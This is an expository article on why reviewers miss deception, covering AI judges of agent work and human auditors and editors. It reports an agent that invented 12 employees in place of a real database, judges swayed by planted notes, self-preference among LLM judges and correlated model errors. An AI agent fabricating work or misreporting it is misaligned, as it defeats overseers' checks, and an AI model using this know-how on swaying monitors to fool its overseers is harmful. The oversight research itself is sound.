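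Under-investigation means that the judge searches less well than it did without the note, and stops once something seems to support the note. In the clearest example, which is also the closest to fraud, an agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but instead built and analyzed its own tables of 12 invented employees. Without a note, the judge used its tools 30 times, counted the records in the real tables and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. In another run, the judge had a note stating that the work met every requirement. It used its tools 11 times and never queried the real tables, although it had seen them listed. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample data, but called this a minor concern and gave the work 95.

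Most of the two Claude judges' failures were over-trust, about 11% were under-investigation, and the rest were hallucination. The two open-weight judges had a more even mix of the three. Models assigned these labels. When three people independently labeled 97 of the failures, their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models had labeled 26 of the same 97 failures as hallucination, compared with the people's 9, so the models' labels probably overstate how often judges hallucinate.

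### Why more checking did not protect the Claude judges

The Claude judges gave in more often in longer reviews, while the open-weight judges gave in less often. The correlation between the number of steps in a review and a wrong reversal was +0.23 for Sonnet and +0.21 for Opus, compared with −0.12 for Qwen3 and −0.27 for GPT-OSS. The Claude results don't fit the explanation that deference comes from laziness, since judges that checked more should then have given in less often.

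More checking may not help a judge that trusts an expert too much. If the judge has already confirmed all 200 rows, counting them again won't help, because it makes its mistake afterwards, when it gives the expert's word too much weight against its own count.

It is less clear why checking more goes with deferring more. The disagreement may cause the extra checks. In the database case, the judge ran nine checks with the note and five without it, because it went back to look for whatever the expert might have seen. Difficult tasks could also produce both long reviews and uncertain verdicts. Nobody assigned the judges to check more or less, so these correlations don't show that telling a judge to check more would make it more deferential.

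### Easier to condemn than to approve

A note could sway a judge toward a pass or a fail. The table's first column of figures gives the share of correct passes that a negative note turned into fails, and the second gives the share of correct fails that a positive note turned into passes.

| Type of work | Good work condemned | Bad work approved |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
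| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Bug fixes | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five types, AI judges were easier to persuade to condemn good work than to approve bad work. Payne and Ramsay's senior auditors, by contrast, were no more skeptical after a warning of high fraud risk than when they received no assessment. The comparison is loose, because the auditors rated a client's honesty while the judges decided whether an agent had finished a task. But it suggests that an AI reviewer that defers to others may make many false accusations, whereas a deferential auditor would mostly err by missing fraud.

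This may be because almost any piece of work has some debatable detail, like the missing link, that can justify a fail, while a judge who approves bad work has to explain away a definite fault. Bug fixes may be the exception because the agents had usually run tests that passed, which gave the judge an easy reason to approve. Brown and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen some of these widely used tasks in training.

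Reviewers that approve bad work less readily may still approve much of it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of deceptive documents, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 16%. But suppose the second reviewer learns that the first approved the document and therefore drops 34% of its correct objections, the rate for databases. It then misses about 60% of what the first reviewer let through, and the pair misses about 24%. The second review still helps, but deceiving the first reviewer makes it easier to deceive the second.

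### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note, using only Sonnet. The judge received a failed piece of work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and ticked a box for each kind it saw. The note named every kind of error on the list. They measured the share of the boxes left unticked without the note that it made the judge tick. If the judge ticked two of seven boxes without the note and four with it, the effect was two of the remaining five, or 40%.

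The note's effect was 80% when it cited a domain expert, 62% when it cited nobody, 54% when it cited an automated checker and 38% when it cited another language model. The effect also varied with the certainty of the wording, from 62% for "definitely" to 22% for "possibly". A note that stated the errors were present had about twice the effect of one that asked the judge to check for them. The strongest note's effect fell from 77% to 43% when it appeared in the log of the agent's work instead of the judge's instructions. These figures measure how much the notes influenced the judge, not how often they led it into error, because there was no answer key for the boxes and some of the extra ticks may have been right.

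Anchoring in people seems to depend less on who supplies the number. In *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, participants gave higher estimates after a high anchor than after a low one, and there was no sign that a credible source widened the gap. Even a number from a wheel of fortune, which has no credibility, shifts people's estimates. Sonnet's response to the notes looks more like deference to testimony, which people also show but which is distinct from anchoring.

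### Remedies and their costs

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompts meant to make GPT-4.1 more careful, but neither stopped an earlier score from lowering the new one. One told the model to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On the summary, an earlier score lowered the average by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on how high the earlier one was, but it was still lower overall. Step-by-step analysis used 18% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, and the warning used 6% more.

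The warning worked better on the messaging labels. On items the older model had labeled correctly, GPT-4.1 was 74% accurate with or without a false label. Only 4% of its correct answers switched to the false label, compared with 10% under the ordinary prompt. But when it tried to correct the older model's mistakes, seeing the wrong label still lowered its success rate from 30% to 23%. Because the warning failed on the other task with the same model, it is worth testing before relying on it.

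Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet and also counted the wrong verdicts that a note corrected. Sonnet's starting rate in this test was higher than its average across all the verdicts.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Rules drawn from the judge's own past reviews | 8% | 13% |
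| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to overturn fails that cite no specific fault | 16% | 29% |

The checklist prevented few errors and blocked many corrections. Like longer reviews, it fails because a judge that overrides the evidence it has can also override a completed checklist. The second pass had little effect, good or bad. The one-line warning worked best, but Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against an unexpected influence.

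Whether the warning is worth having depends on how good the notes are. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the note is right and the judge wrong. The warning gives up 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points of corrections in those cases, and prevents 18 − 5 = 13 points of errors in the others. It therefore costs more correct verdicts than it saves when

0.18 × r > 0.13 × (1 − r)

or when r is above about 42%. A developer whose notes come from a careless first screening should use the warning. One whose notes come from a skilled human reviewer might be better off without it, at least if false passes and false fails do equal harm.

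Some of those corrections are also more valuable than others. Across the four judges, the note prompted a new check in about a third of them. In one case, an agent claimed a film appeared on a director's published list of favorites, and the website blocked the page. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, and the film was not on it. In 29% of the corrections, the judge only adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

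Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt where possible, which protects the judge's independence but removes useful hints along with false ones. A developer could try to keep both the independence and the useful hints by having the judge record a verdict before it sees the note, then letting it change that verdict only if it finds a new fact. The archived list in the film case would count as a new fact, but the expert's word, which was all the judge had in the database case, would not. Neither team tested this, and a judge could still get around the rule by inventing evidence unless someone checked the new fact.

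## Judging a report without its underlying evidence

A reviewer who judges independently can still approve a false report, because the report may contain no visible errors. Suppose a researcher invents measurements for 100 patients and runs the usual statistical tests on them. The averages, percentages and test results in the paper will all agree with each other, because a computer calculated them correctly from the same invented data. A forger who makes up the summary figures directly may report an impossible one, such as a percentage that no whole number of patients could produce. The first researcher's paper contains no such error, so a reader can expose it only with outside evidence, such as hospital records.

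### Thirty-nine contradictions in one paper

Even when a paper contains slips, most readers overlook them. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a real paper on the STAR-heart study, which compared 191 heart failure patients given stem cell treatment with 200 untreated patients. The STAR-heart paper contained at least 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. For instance, it reported that 18.1% of the untreated patients had a certain kind of damaged artery, although 36 patients would be 18.0% and 37 would be 18.5%. One measurement went from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

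Cole and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average, the readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

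Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes on the task. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Even readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Careful readers also find different discrepancies. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists found 479 discrepancies between them, and 62% of these were noticed by only one of the three.

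AI reviewers would probably do much better at this task, since the best ones caught 80% to 91% of the wrong numbers that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. But nobody planted the STAR-heart discrepancies, and Cole and colleagues don't claim that they were fraudulent. A percentage can be wrong because data were missing for a few patients and the researchers forgot to mention it, or because someone moved patients from one group to the other. Cole and colleagues say that the report alone cannot show which, so AI reviewers couldn't tell either. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* makes the same point about clinical trials in general. Readers can establish that published numbers are impossible, but finding out why takes an investigation.

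### Asking for the patient data

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) looked at what happens when a reviewer can see more than the paper. As an editor at *Anaesthesia*, he checked all 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He looked for copied figures and numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

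| | With patient data (153 trials) | Without patient data (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Classed as zombie | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle concludes that having patient data increased the detection of false data about 20-fold. This overstates the effect, because he did not choose at random which authors to ask for the data. For the first two years he asked only when a trial already looked suspicious, for example because its results were incredible or its authors had submitted false data before. Such trials would have had a high rate of false data anyway. In early 2019 the journal began asking for the data when a trial was submitted, but only from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and South Korea. Trials from those countries may have differed from the rest.

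A fairer comparison counts all the trials before and after the policy change, whether or not Carlisle had their patient data. Before the change, he had patient data for 5% of the trials and found false data in 4%. Afterwards, he had patient data for 65% and found false data in 29%. A shift in where the trials came from can't explain the rise, because his figure for the five countries that submitted the most trials also rose, from about 7% to about 38%. The new policy therefore seems to have exposed between five and eight times as much false data. Submissions could also have become worse over the same period, although the date of submission made no clear difference in Carlisle's statistical model once he accounted for whether he had the patient data.

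The study has two other weaknesses. Carlisle made every judgment himself, knowing who the authors were, and he acknowledges that he might have been more lenient toward some trials if other people had submitted them. "False" is also broader than "fraudulent". The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what looked like unintentional errors, so the study measured how well he detected deception and honest error together.

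The 2% in the table is the share of trials in which Carlisle could see false data without a spreadsheet, and the true share was probably much higher. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a screening of 374 trials used in medical reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. Of those trials, 95 (25%) were too untrustworthy to include.

Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes a later nine-month period in which the journal requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to peer reviewers. Asking everyone removes the selection by country and suspicion, but authors can still choose not to reply, and someone with invented data has an obvious reason not to.

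### Why a spreadsheet is harder to fake

A typical paper in Carlisle's collection reported averages for about five characteristics measured before treatment, such as age and weight, while the typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. A forger has to make all of those cells look real, and a reviewer who has the spreadsheet has far more places to find a pattern that real patients would not produce.

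Reviewers can still run one test on the averages. In a randomized trial, chance alone decides which patients join which group, so statisticians know roughly how much the groups' starting averages should differ. Carlisle calculated a p-value for each trial. A low p-value means that chance would rarely produce the averages in the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had decided to investigate trials with p-values below 0.01, but 84% of the trials in which Carlisle found false data had p-values above that level. A journal that requested spreadsheets only after a low p-value would have missed most of these trials.

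Carlisle occasionally identified a zombie trial from the paper alone. One of the three he identified this way reported 32 rates, all of which came from even numbers of patients. If odd and even numbers are equally likely and the rates are independent, the chance of this is about one in four billion.

In the spreadsheets, he often found blocks of copied numbers. A simple calculation shows why even a short copied block is suspicious. Suppose that patients' heights take 30 equally common values. The chance that five patients in a row have exactly the same heights as another particular five in a row is 1 in 30⁵, or about 1 in 24 million. A spreadsheet of 500 patients contains about 123,000 pairs of such runs, so the expected number of accidental repeats is

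123,000 / 24,300,000 ≈ 0.005

Real heights cluster around the average, which makes coincidences more common than this, but a repeat across several columns at once needs an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, since people sometimes paste the same block twice by mistake. The averages in the paper wouldn't reveal the repeat, whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Carlisle himself had edited one of the zombie trials through five revisions before the journal published it. The journal did not request the trial's spreadsheet until the month of publication. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and copied segments became obvious once he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

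Having the spreadsheet did not always help Carlisle, though. In another case he overlooked repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. Three further trials by one group included some of the same patients with their ages, heights or weights changed. He noticed this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

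These forgers copied because inventing thousands of realistic numbers by hand is tedious. Someone who used a computer program to generate each patient's data separately, with realistic relationships between age, weight and blood pressure, would leave no copied blocks. If Carlisle received any forgeries like that, he could not count them. A reviewer needs evidence that the author did not produce to catch them.

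### Thirteen letters about money that was not there

Auditors typically get such evidence by asking a third party, often a bank, to confirm what a company says it holds. This check failed for the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

Between March 2016 and April 2018, a director of Citadelle, a small accounting firm in Singapore, issued 13 false confirmation letters. They stated that Citadelle was holding about €1.1 billion for Wirecard in escrow accounts, which one party looks after on behalf of another. The letters covered three financial years, according to The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026), so the same false assurance was available for successive audits. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that a court found the director intended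 to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors. The court sentenced him to 10 years in prison and a second man, who instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. Both men said they would appeal.

Citadelle, the firm named on the letters, did send them, so an auditor who telephoned it to check would presumably have heard the same lie. The forgery at Parmalat, an Italian food company, was easier to expose because the bank it named had no part in the deception. The SEC alleged that auditors approved a subsidiary's 2002 accounts based on a forged confirmation of assets worth €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The bank's answer to the auditors revealed the forgery in December 2003.

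How much is a confirmation worth if the person who signs it might be dishonest? Suppose that honest trustees always tell the truth, and that if the money is missing, there is a 10% chance that the trustee is helping to hide it. A confirmation then arrives every time the money exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't:

likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.10 = 10

Letters from 13 unrelated trustees, each confirming the same money, would raise this figure from 10 to 10¹³. Thirteen letters from one trustee would leave it at 10, because a dishonest trustee who signs the first letter will sign the others. If the company's managers chose the trustee, even 10 may be too high.

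The false letters don't excuse the auditors, who worked for the accounting firm EY. Germany's audit regulator found the audits grossly negligent, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). The regulator also fined EY's German arm €500,000 for breach of professional duty, a decision The Independent described as open to appeal. An investigator for the German parliament reportedly concluded that EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own statements and documents, not from neutral parties such as banks. Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* attributes this to a single anonymous source, but it points to the check that mattered, which was to confirm Citadelle's word directly with the banks where the money was supposed to be.

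### What a reviewer of an AI agent can see

An AI reviewer may see only a report, like someone reading a clinical trial paper, or it may have more direct evidence, like someone who can examine the patients. Suppose an agent is asked to delete a company's old backups and keep those from the latest month, and it reports that it has done so.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer may still miss |
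|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Whether the account is plausible and consistent | Whether any of it happened |
| The full record of the agent's actions | Which commands the agent ran and what messages came back | Whether the commands had the intended effect |
| The resulting files and systems | Which backups exist now | How the agent did it, for example by using a password without permission |

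The files show the agent's result, and the record shows how the agent reached it. A report can make false claims about either, so a reviewer with the files does not necessarily know more than one with the record.

If reviewers fail mainly because they lack evidence, the same model should judge the same work much better once it can inspect the files. More time to think should help less, because reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

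### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first prediction directly. It used 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, reorganizing files, changing databases or editing office documents. People and automated checks determined which attempts had succeeded and which had failed. A judge without tools received only the agent's answer or the record of its actions. A judge with tools could also search the web or examine a copy of the computer system as the agent had left it.

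The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the two models that Shi and colleagues tested both ways.

| Work under review | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web searches | 61 | 66 | 64 | 72 |
| Deep web searches | 68 | 76 | 63 | 82 |
| Files | 60 | 68 | 60 | 73 |
| Databases | 66 | 67 | 66 | 73 |
| Presentations | 45 | 76 | 58 | 83 |
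| Text documents | 48 | 72 | 70 | 79 |
| Spreadsheets | 64 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both models improved by about 13 points on average and scored higher on every kind of work. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations and text documents, probably because a list of clicks shows little of how a slide turned out. Both gained least on databases, where the messages in the record may already have shown most of the result.

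Extra reasoning made less difference. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its lowest reasoning setting, 76.0 at the middle one and 73.8 at the highest. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 77 whether or not it reasoned before answering. When Shi and colleagues allowed the judge more tool-use steps, its scores rose on every kind of work where they tried this, and the first few extra steps helped most.

A better model can partly make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini scored with them at two of its three reasoning settings. More evidence did not always improve the verdict. Judges did worse when they saw both a screenshot of a text document and a written description of the screen than when they saw the screenshot alone.

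The scores don't establish that tools help judges catch bad work. Shi and colleagues appear to use F1 to measure how well a judge recognizes good work, combining the share of good work that it passes with the share of its passes that are right. If half the work is good, a judge that passes everything scores 67. GPT-5 mini scored well below that without tools, at 45 and 48, which suggests that it was rejecting a lot of good work.

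A more lenient threshold could therefore produce much of the improvement. A strict judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 might pass 32% of the good work and 7% of the bad, for an F1 of 46. With the same sensitivity but a lenient threshold, it might pass 84% of the good work and 50% of the bad, for an F1 of 72. That gain is about as large as GPT-5 mini's on text documents, even though the judge is no better at telling good work from bad and approves seven times as much of the bad. Separate hit and false alarm rates would show whether this happened.

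The agents in this experiment had also failed at some tasks, and nobody had asked them to hide it, so the results are evidence about detecting unsuccessful work, whether or not the agents reported it honestly. AuditFraudBench compares judging a passage alone with judging it alongside the corrected figures, and the difference suggests the same thing about real misstatements. But the benchmark includes no honest companies, so it can't settle the question either.

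### What more access can fix, and what it can't

Carlisle's results suggest a stronger test. An agentic judge could run most of his checks as code, including sorting the rows and searching for repeated blocks. Researchers could give one model the same trials with and without the spreadsheets, chosen at random. They could also include honest trials and trials with innocent copying mistakes. This would remove the selection problem and show how many honest authors the model accused.

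Access to the underlying evidence can help only if the reviewer uses it. Zubeldia and colleagues tested a coding agent that could check calculations but didn't do so until it received detailed instructions. Brown and colleagues found that judges sometimes gather the right evidence and then defer to a false note. A developer who gives a judge more files without changing its instructions may see little benefit.

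The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount. An automatic record of an agent's commands, which the agent can't edit, is like an answer from a bank that has no part in the fraud. A progress log that the agent writes itself is more like a letter from Citadelle. Similarly, if an agent writes both a program and its tests, a judge that sees the tests pass learns only that the two are consistent with each other. Ten more tests by the same agent may add as little as the twelve further letters did, and a developer can learn more from one test that the agent has never seen.

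Missing evidence is a harder problem. An agent might run an analysis on a different computer, discard an unwelcome result and bring back only a favorable one. Every file the judge can open would then be genuine. The judge could notice the gap only if it knew what else should be there, such as a record of how many analyses the agent had started.

Reviewers of AI agents could have one advantage over auditors and journal editors, because a complete record of an agent's actions includes what the agent had seen before it wrote its report. If an error message appears there and the agent then reports success, the reviewer can rule out that the agent never received the information, though not that it overlooked it. An editor who finds copied rows in a spreadsheet has to ask the authors' university to find out who copied them and why, and Carlisle describes great difficulty in getting universities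 to investigate at all.

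## Reviewers who depend on the author or resemble it

Even a reviewer who has the underlying evidence and notices a red flag may not follow it up. Following up takes time that an audit budget may not cover, delays other work and can annoy the client. Most red flags also turn out to have innocent explanations. The client pays the auditors, while the investors who would suffer from a fraud are strangers to them. Hobson and colleagues point out that US law offers money to some whistleblowers, but not to auditors who expose a client's fraud.

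Even an honest auditor can give in to these pressures. In motivated reasoning, people readily accept evidence for the conclusion they prefer and look for faults in evidence against it, while believing they are being objective. An auditor who hopes that a missing contract is harmless might accept a manager's first explanation but demand documents from an employee who alleges fraud. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls its account of this "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

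### Working for someone who wants a particular answer

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

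These auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the title of the consent form mentioned independence and bias. They also had no real client to please. But none of the cases involved fraud, so the experiment shows leniency in gray areas rather than a failure to detect deception.

Two further experiments with members of the public looked for the cause. In the first, the buyer and the seller of an invented company each had an agent who advised them on its value. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, so they kept favouring their own side even when it cost them money. The buyers'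 agents believed that their role had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million on average, although those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

The private valuations did not differ significantly between agents on a fixed fee and agents whose pay depended on the deal or on pleasing their client. In the second experiment, all agents received a fixed fee, and it made no significant difference whether they had chatted with their client or never met. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to someone influenced agents' private beliefs more than money did. But each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six groups, so a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone undetected. The stronger finding is that agents seemed to believe their biased valuations. Heavier penalties may deter auditors who knowingly favor a client but can do little about auditors who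 think they are being fair.

In 1997, Bazerman and two colleagues went further and called it "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective under existing arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* disputes this, because the bias disappeared in its experiment when people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to follow the group's goals. An audit firm's culture might therefore counteract a client's influence, if the firm really wants its staff to be skeptical.

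### Marking down skepticism that finds nothing

Audit firms don't always reward skepticism. In experiments in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors evaluated a junior auditor who had investigated an issue. The junior's judgment and actions were the same in every version, but supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* (Schaefer and Brazel) reports that the penalty remained even if the supervisor had approved the extra work. Auditors in the field expect their supervisors to react this way.

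A supervisor who can't see why a junior chose to investigate has some reason to judge the junior by results, since a string of fruitless checks may reflect poor judgment. That reason is much weaker if the supervisor agreed that the check was worthwhile.

Such ratings can discourage useful work. Suppose one red flag in ten leads to a misstatement, each check costs $20,000, and each missed misstatement costs investors $1 million. Checking ten red flags costs $200,000 and saves investors $1 million. But an auditor who checks all ten gets one good rating and nine bad ones. Unless one good rating helps her career more than nine bad ones harm it, she is better off ignoring the red flags.

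Occasional rewards may not solve the problem. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes an experiment with 112 practicing auditors, half of whom read that they had earlier received a reward for a reasonable check that found nothing. These auditors were less likely to act on a new red flag. Their questionnaire answers suggested that they thought they had been lucky and did not want to take another chance. Accounting graduate students, who were not surprised by the reward, became more likely to follow up.

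In another experiment, accounting students identified and investigated more red flags when they read that their supervisor consistently supported such checks. But the students had not yet learned at work that skepticism can count against them, so practicing auditors might take longer to believe a supervisor's promise of support.

### A model has no fees to lose

Developers train language models on people's approval, which can make wrong answers more convincing and could also teach the models to agree with their users. A model has no client or career to lose, but if approval influences it as a fee influences an auditor, it will probably soften its warnings when a user hopes for good news.

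*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this in 3,360 conversations with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user asked for advice about one of 12 investments, of which six were fraudulent, three risky but legitimate, and three ordinary funds. The user asked neutrally in half of the conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. The user then pressured the model in two more messages, for example by mentioning other people who had invested. A separate group of 1,201 American adults played the adviser in the same situations.

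The models' warnings about fraud averaged 4.64 on a five-point scale when the user was enthusiastic and 4.57 when the user was neutral, although Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken them. The table shows how often models and people endorsed an investment in their first reply.

| Investment | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |
| Risky but legitimate | 0.5% | 41% |
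| Ordinary fund | 44% | 78% |

The models gave strong warnings about the frauds and almost none about the ordinary funds, so they could clearly tell the two apart. Their 0% score on the frauds alone would not show this, because a model that endorsed nothing would score the same, and these models did decline to endorse many sound investments.

The later messages had more effect on some models. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points after the first round of pressure, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Even so, models switched to endorsing a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 replies. People who had given a warning reported dropping it 16% to 26% of the time, compared with 0% to 8% for the models. The true gap may be smaller, because the models' replies were rated by GPT-4o. When it also rated people's written replies, it found fewer dropped warnings than people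 had reported.

This is good evidence that training on approval doesn't make models endorse whatever a user wants. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please when the danger is clear. But Powdthavee also cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved harm or deception.

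The experiment is weaker evidence about document review. The human participants were members of the public, not financial professionals, so the result doesn't show that models would beat auditors. The investments matched well-known types of fraud, such as a promise of 40% annual returns with no volatility, and their descriptions contained the evidence. The user was also a potential victim, whereas an auditor's client may have written the deceptive document. A closer test would have the author of a false report ask the reviewer to approve it.

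Another test came closer to a commercial conflict of interest. Powdthavee gave the models instructions, like those a company might write, to keep users satisfied. Every reply still contained a warning, but the warnings were 0.44 points weaker on average. A company that sells AI reviews to the people whose documents it reviews might end up with a more lenient reviewer, even if nobody tells the AI to ignore fraud.

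### Judging its own work

GPT-4o was both one of Powdthavee's seven advisers and the judge that scored them. A second model agreed with GPT-4o's main verdicts on a sample of replies, but a model might still favor its own work.

Researchers call such favoritism self-preference, and it can be hard to distinguish from accuracy. If a model writes the better answer in 80% of comparisons, it should choose its own answer 80% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with more reliable judgments of their quality, and still finds some bias.

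That comparison leaves a less obvious problem. When a model gets a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, so it may also struggle to recognize the right answer. It might choose its own wrong answer simply because it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate guessing from favoritism by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

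self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over the right one 40% of the time and another model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points are self-preference. The table gives some of the results for open-ended requests, where answers were better or worse rather than right or wrong.

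| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Self-preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier sets of experiments and attributed about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. After they corrected for this, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and for Gemma it was large.

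A model may also be lenient because of where its work appears in a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging coding and tool-use actions were more likely to miss a risky or incorrect action when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect.

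Moore and colleagues' agents also stood by positions they had taken earlier, though the cause may be different. Developers should have a model review its work in a new conversation. They should also test how well it reviews its own actions from real use, because Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on prepared examples can make a reviewer look more reliable than it is.

### Different models, same mistakes

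Using a different model as the reviewer avoids self-preference, but it doesn't help if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

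If a model wrongly believes that a drug is safe during pregnancy and says so in a report, a reviewer with the same belief will not notice the error. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when nine models judged answers by 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

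To compare models fairly, the researchers had to allow for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. They found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

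### How much a second reviewer adds

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion, even if neither reviewer sees the other's verdict. If two reviewers each miss a share m of false reports, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

A φ of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same reports. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models. They were wrong about 32% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. The table applies these figures to 1,000 false reports, of which a single reviewer would miss 320.

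| Second reviewer | φ | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 102 |
| Different family | 0.34 | 176 |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 187 |
| Same family | 0.53 | 218 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 320 |

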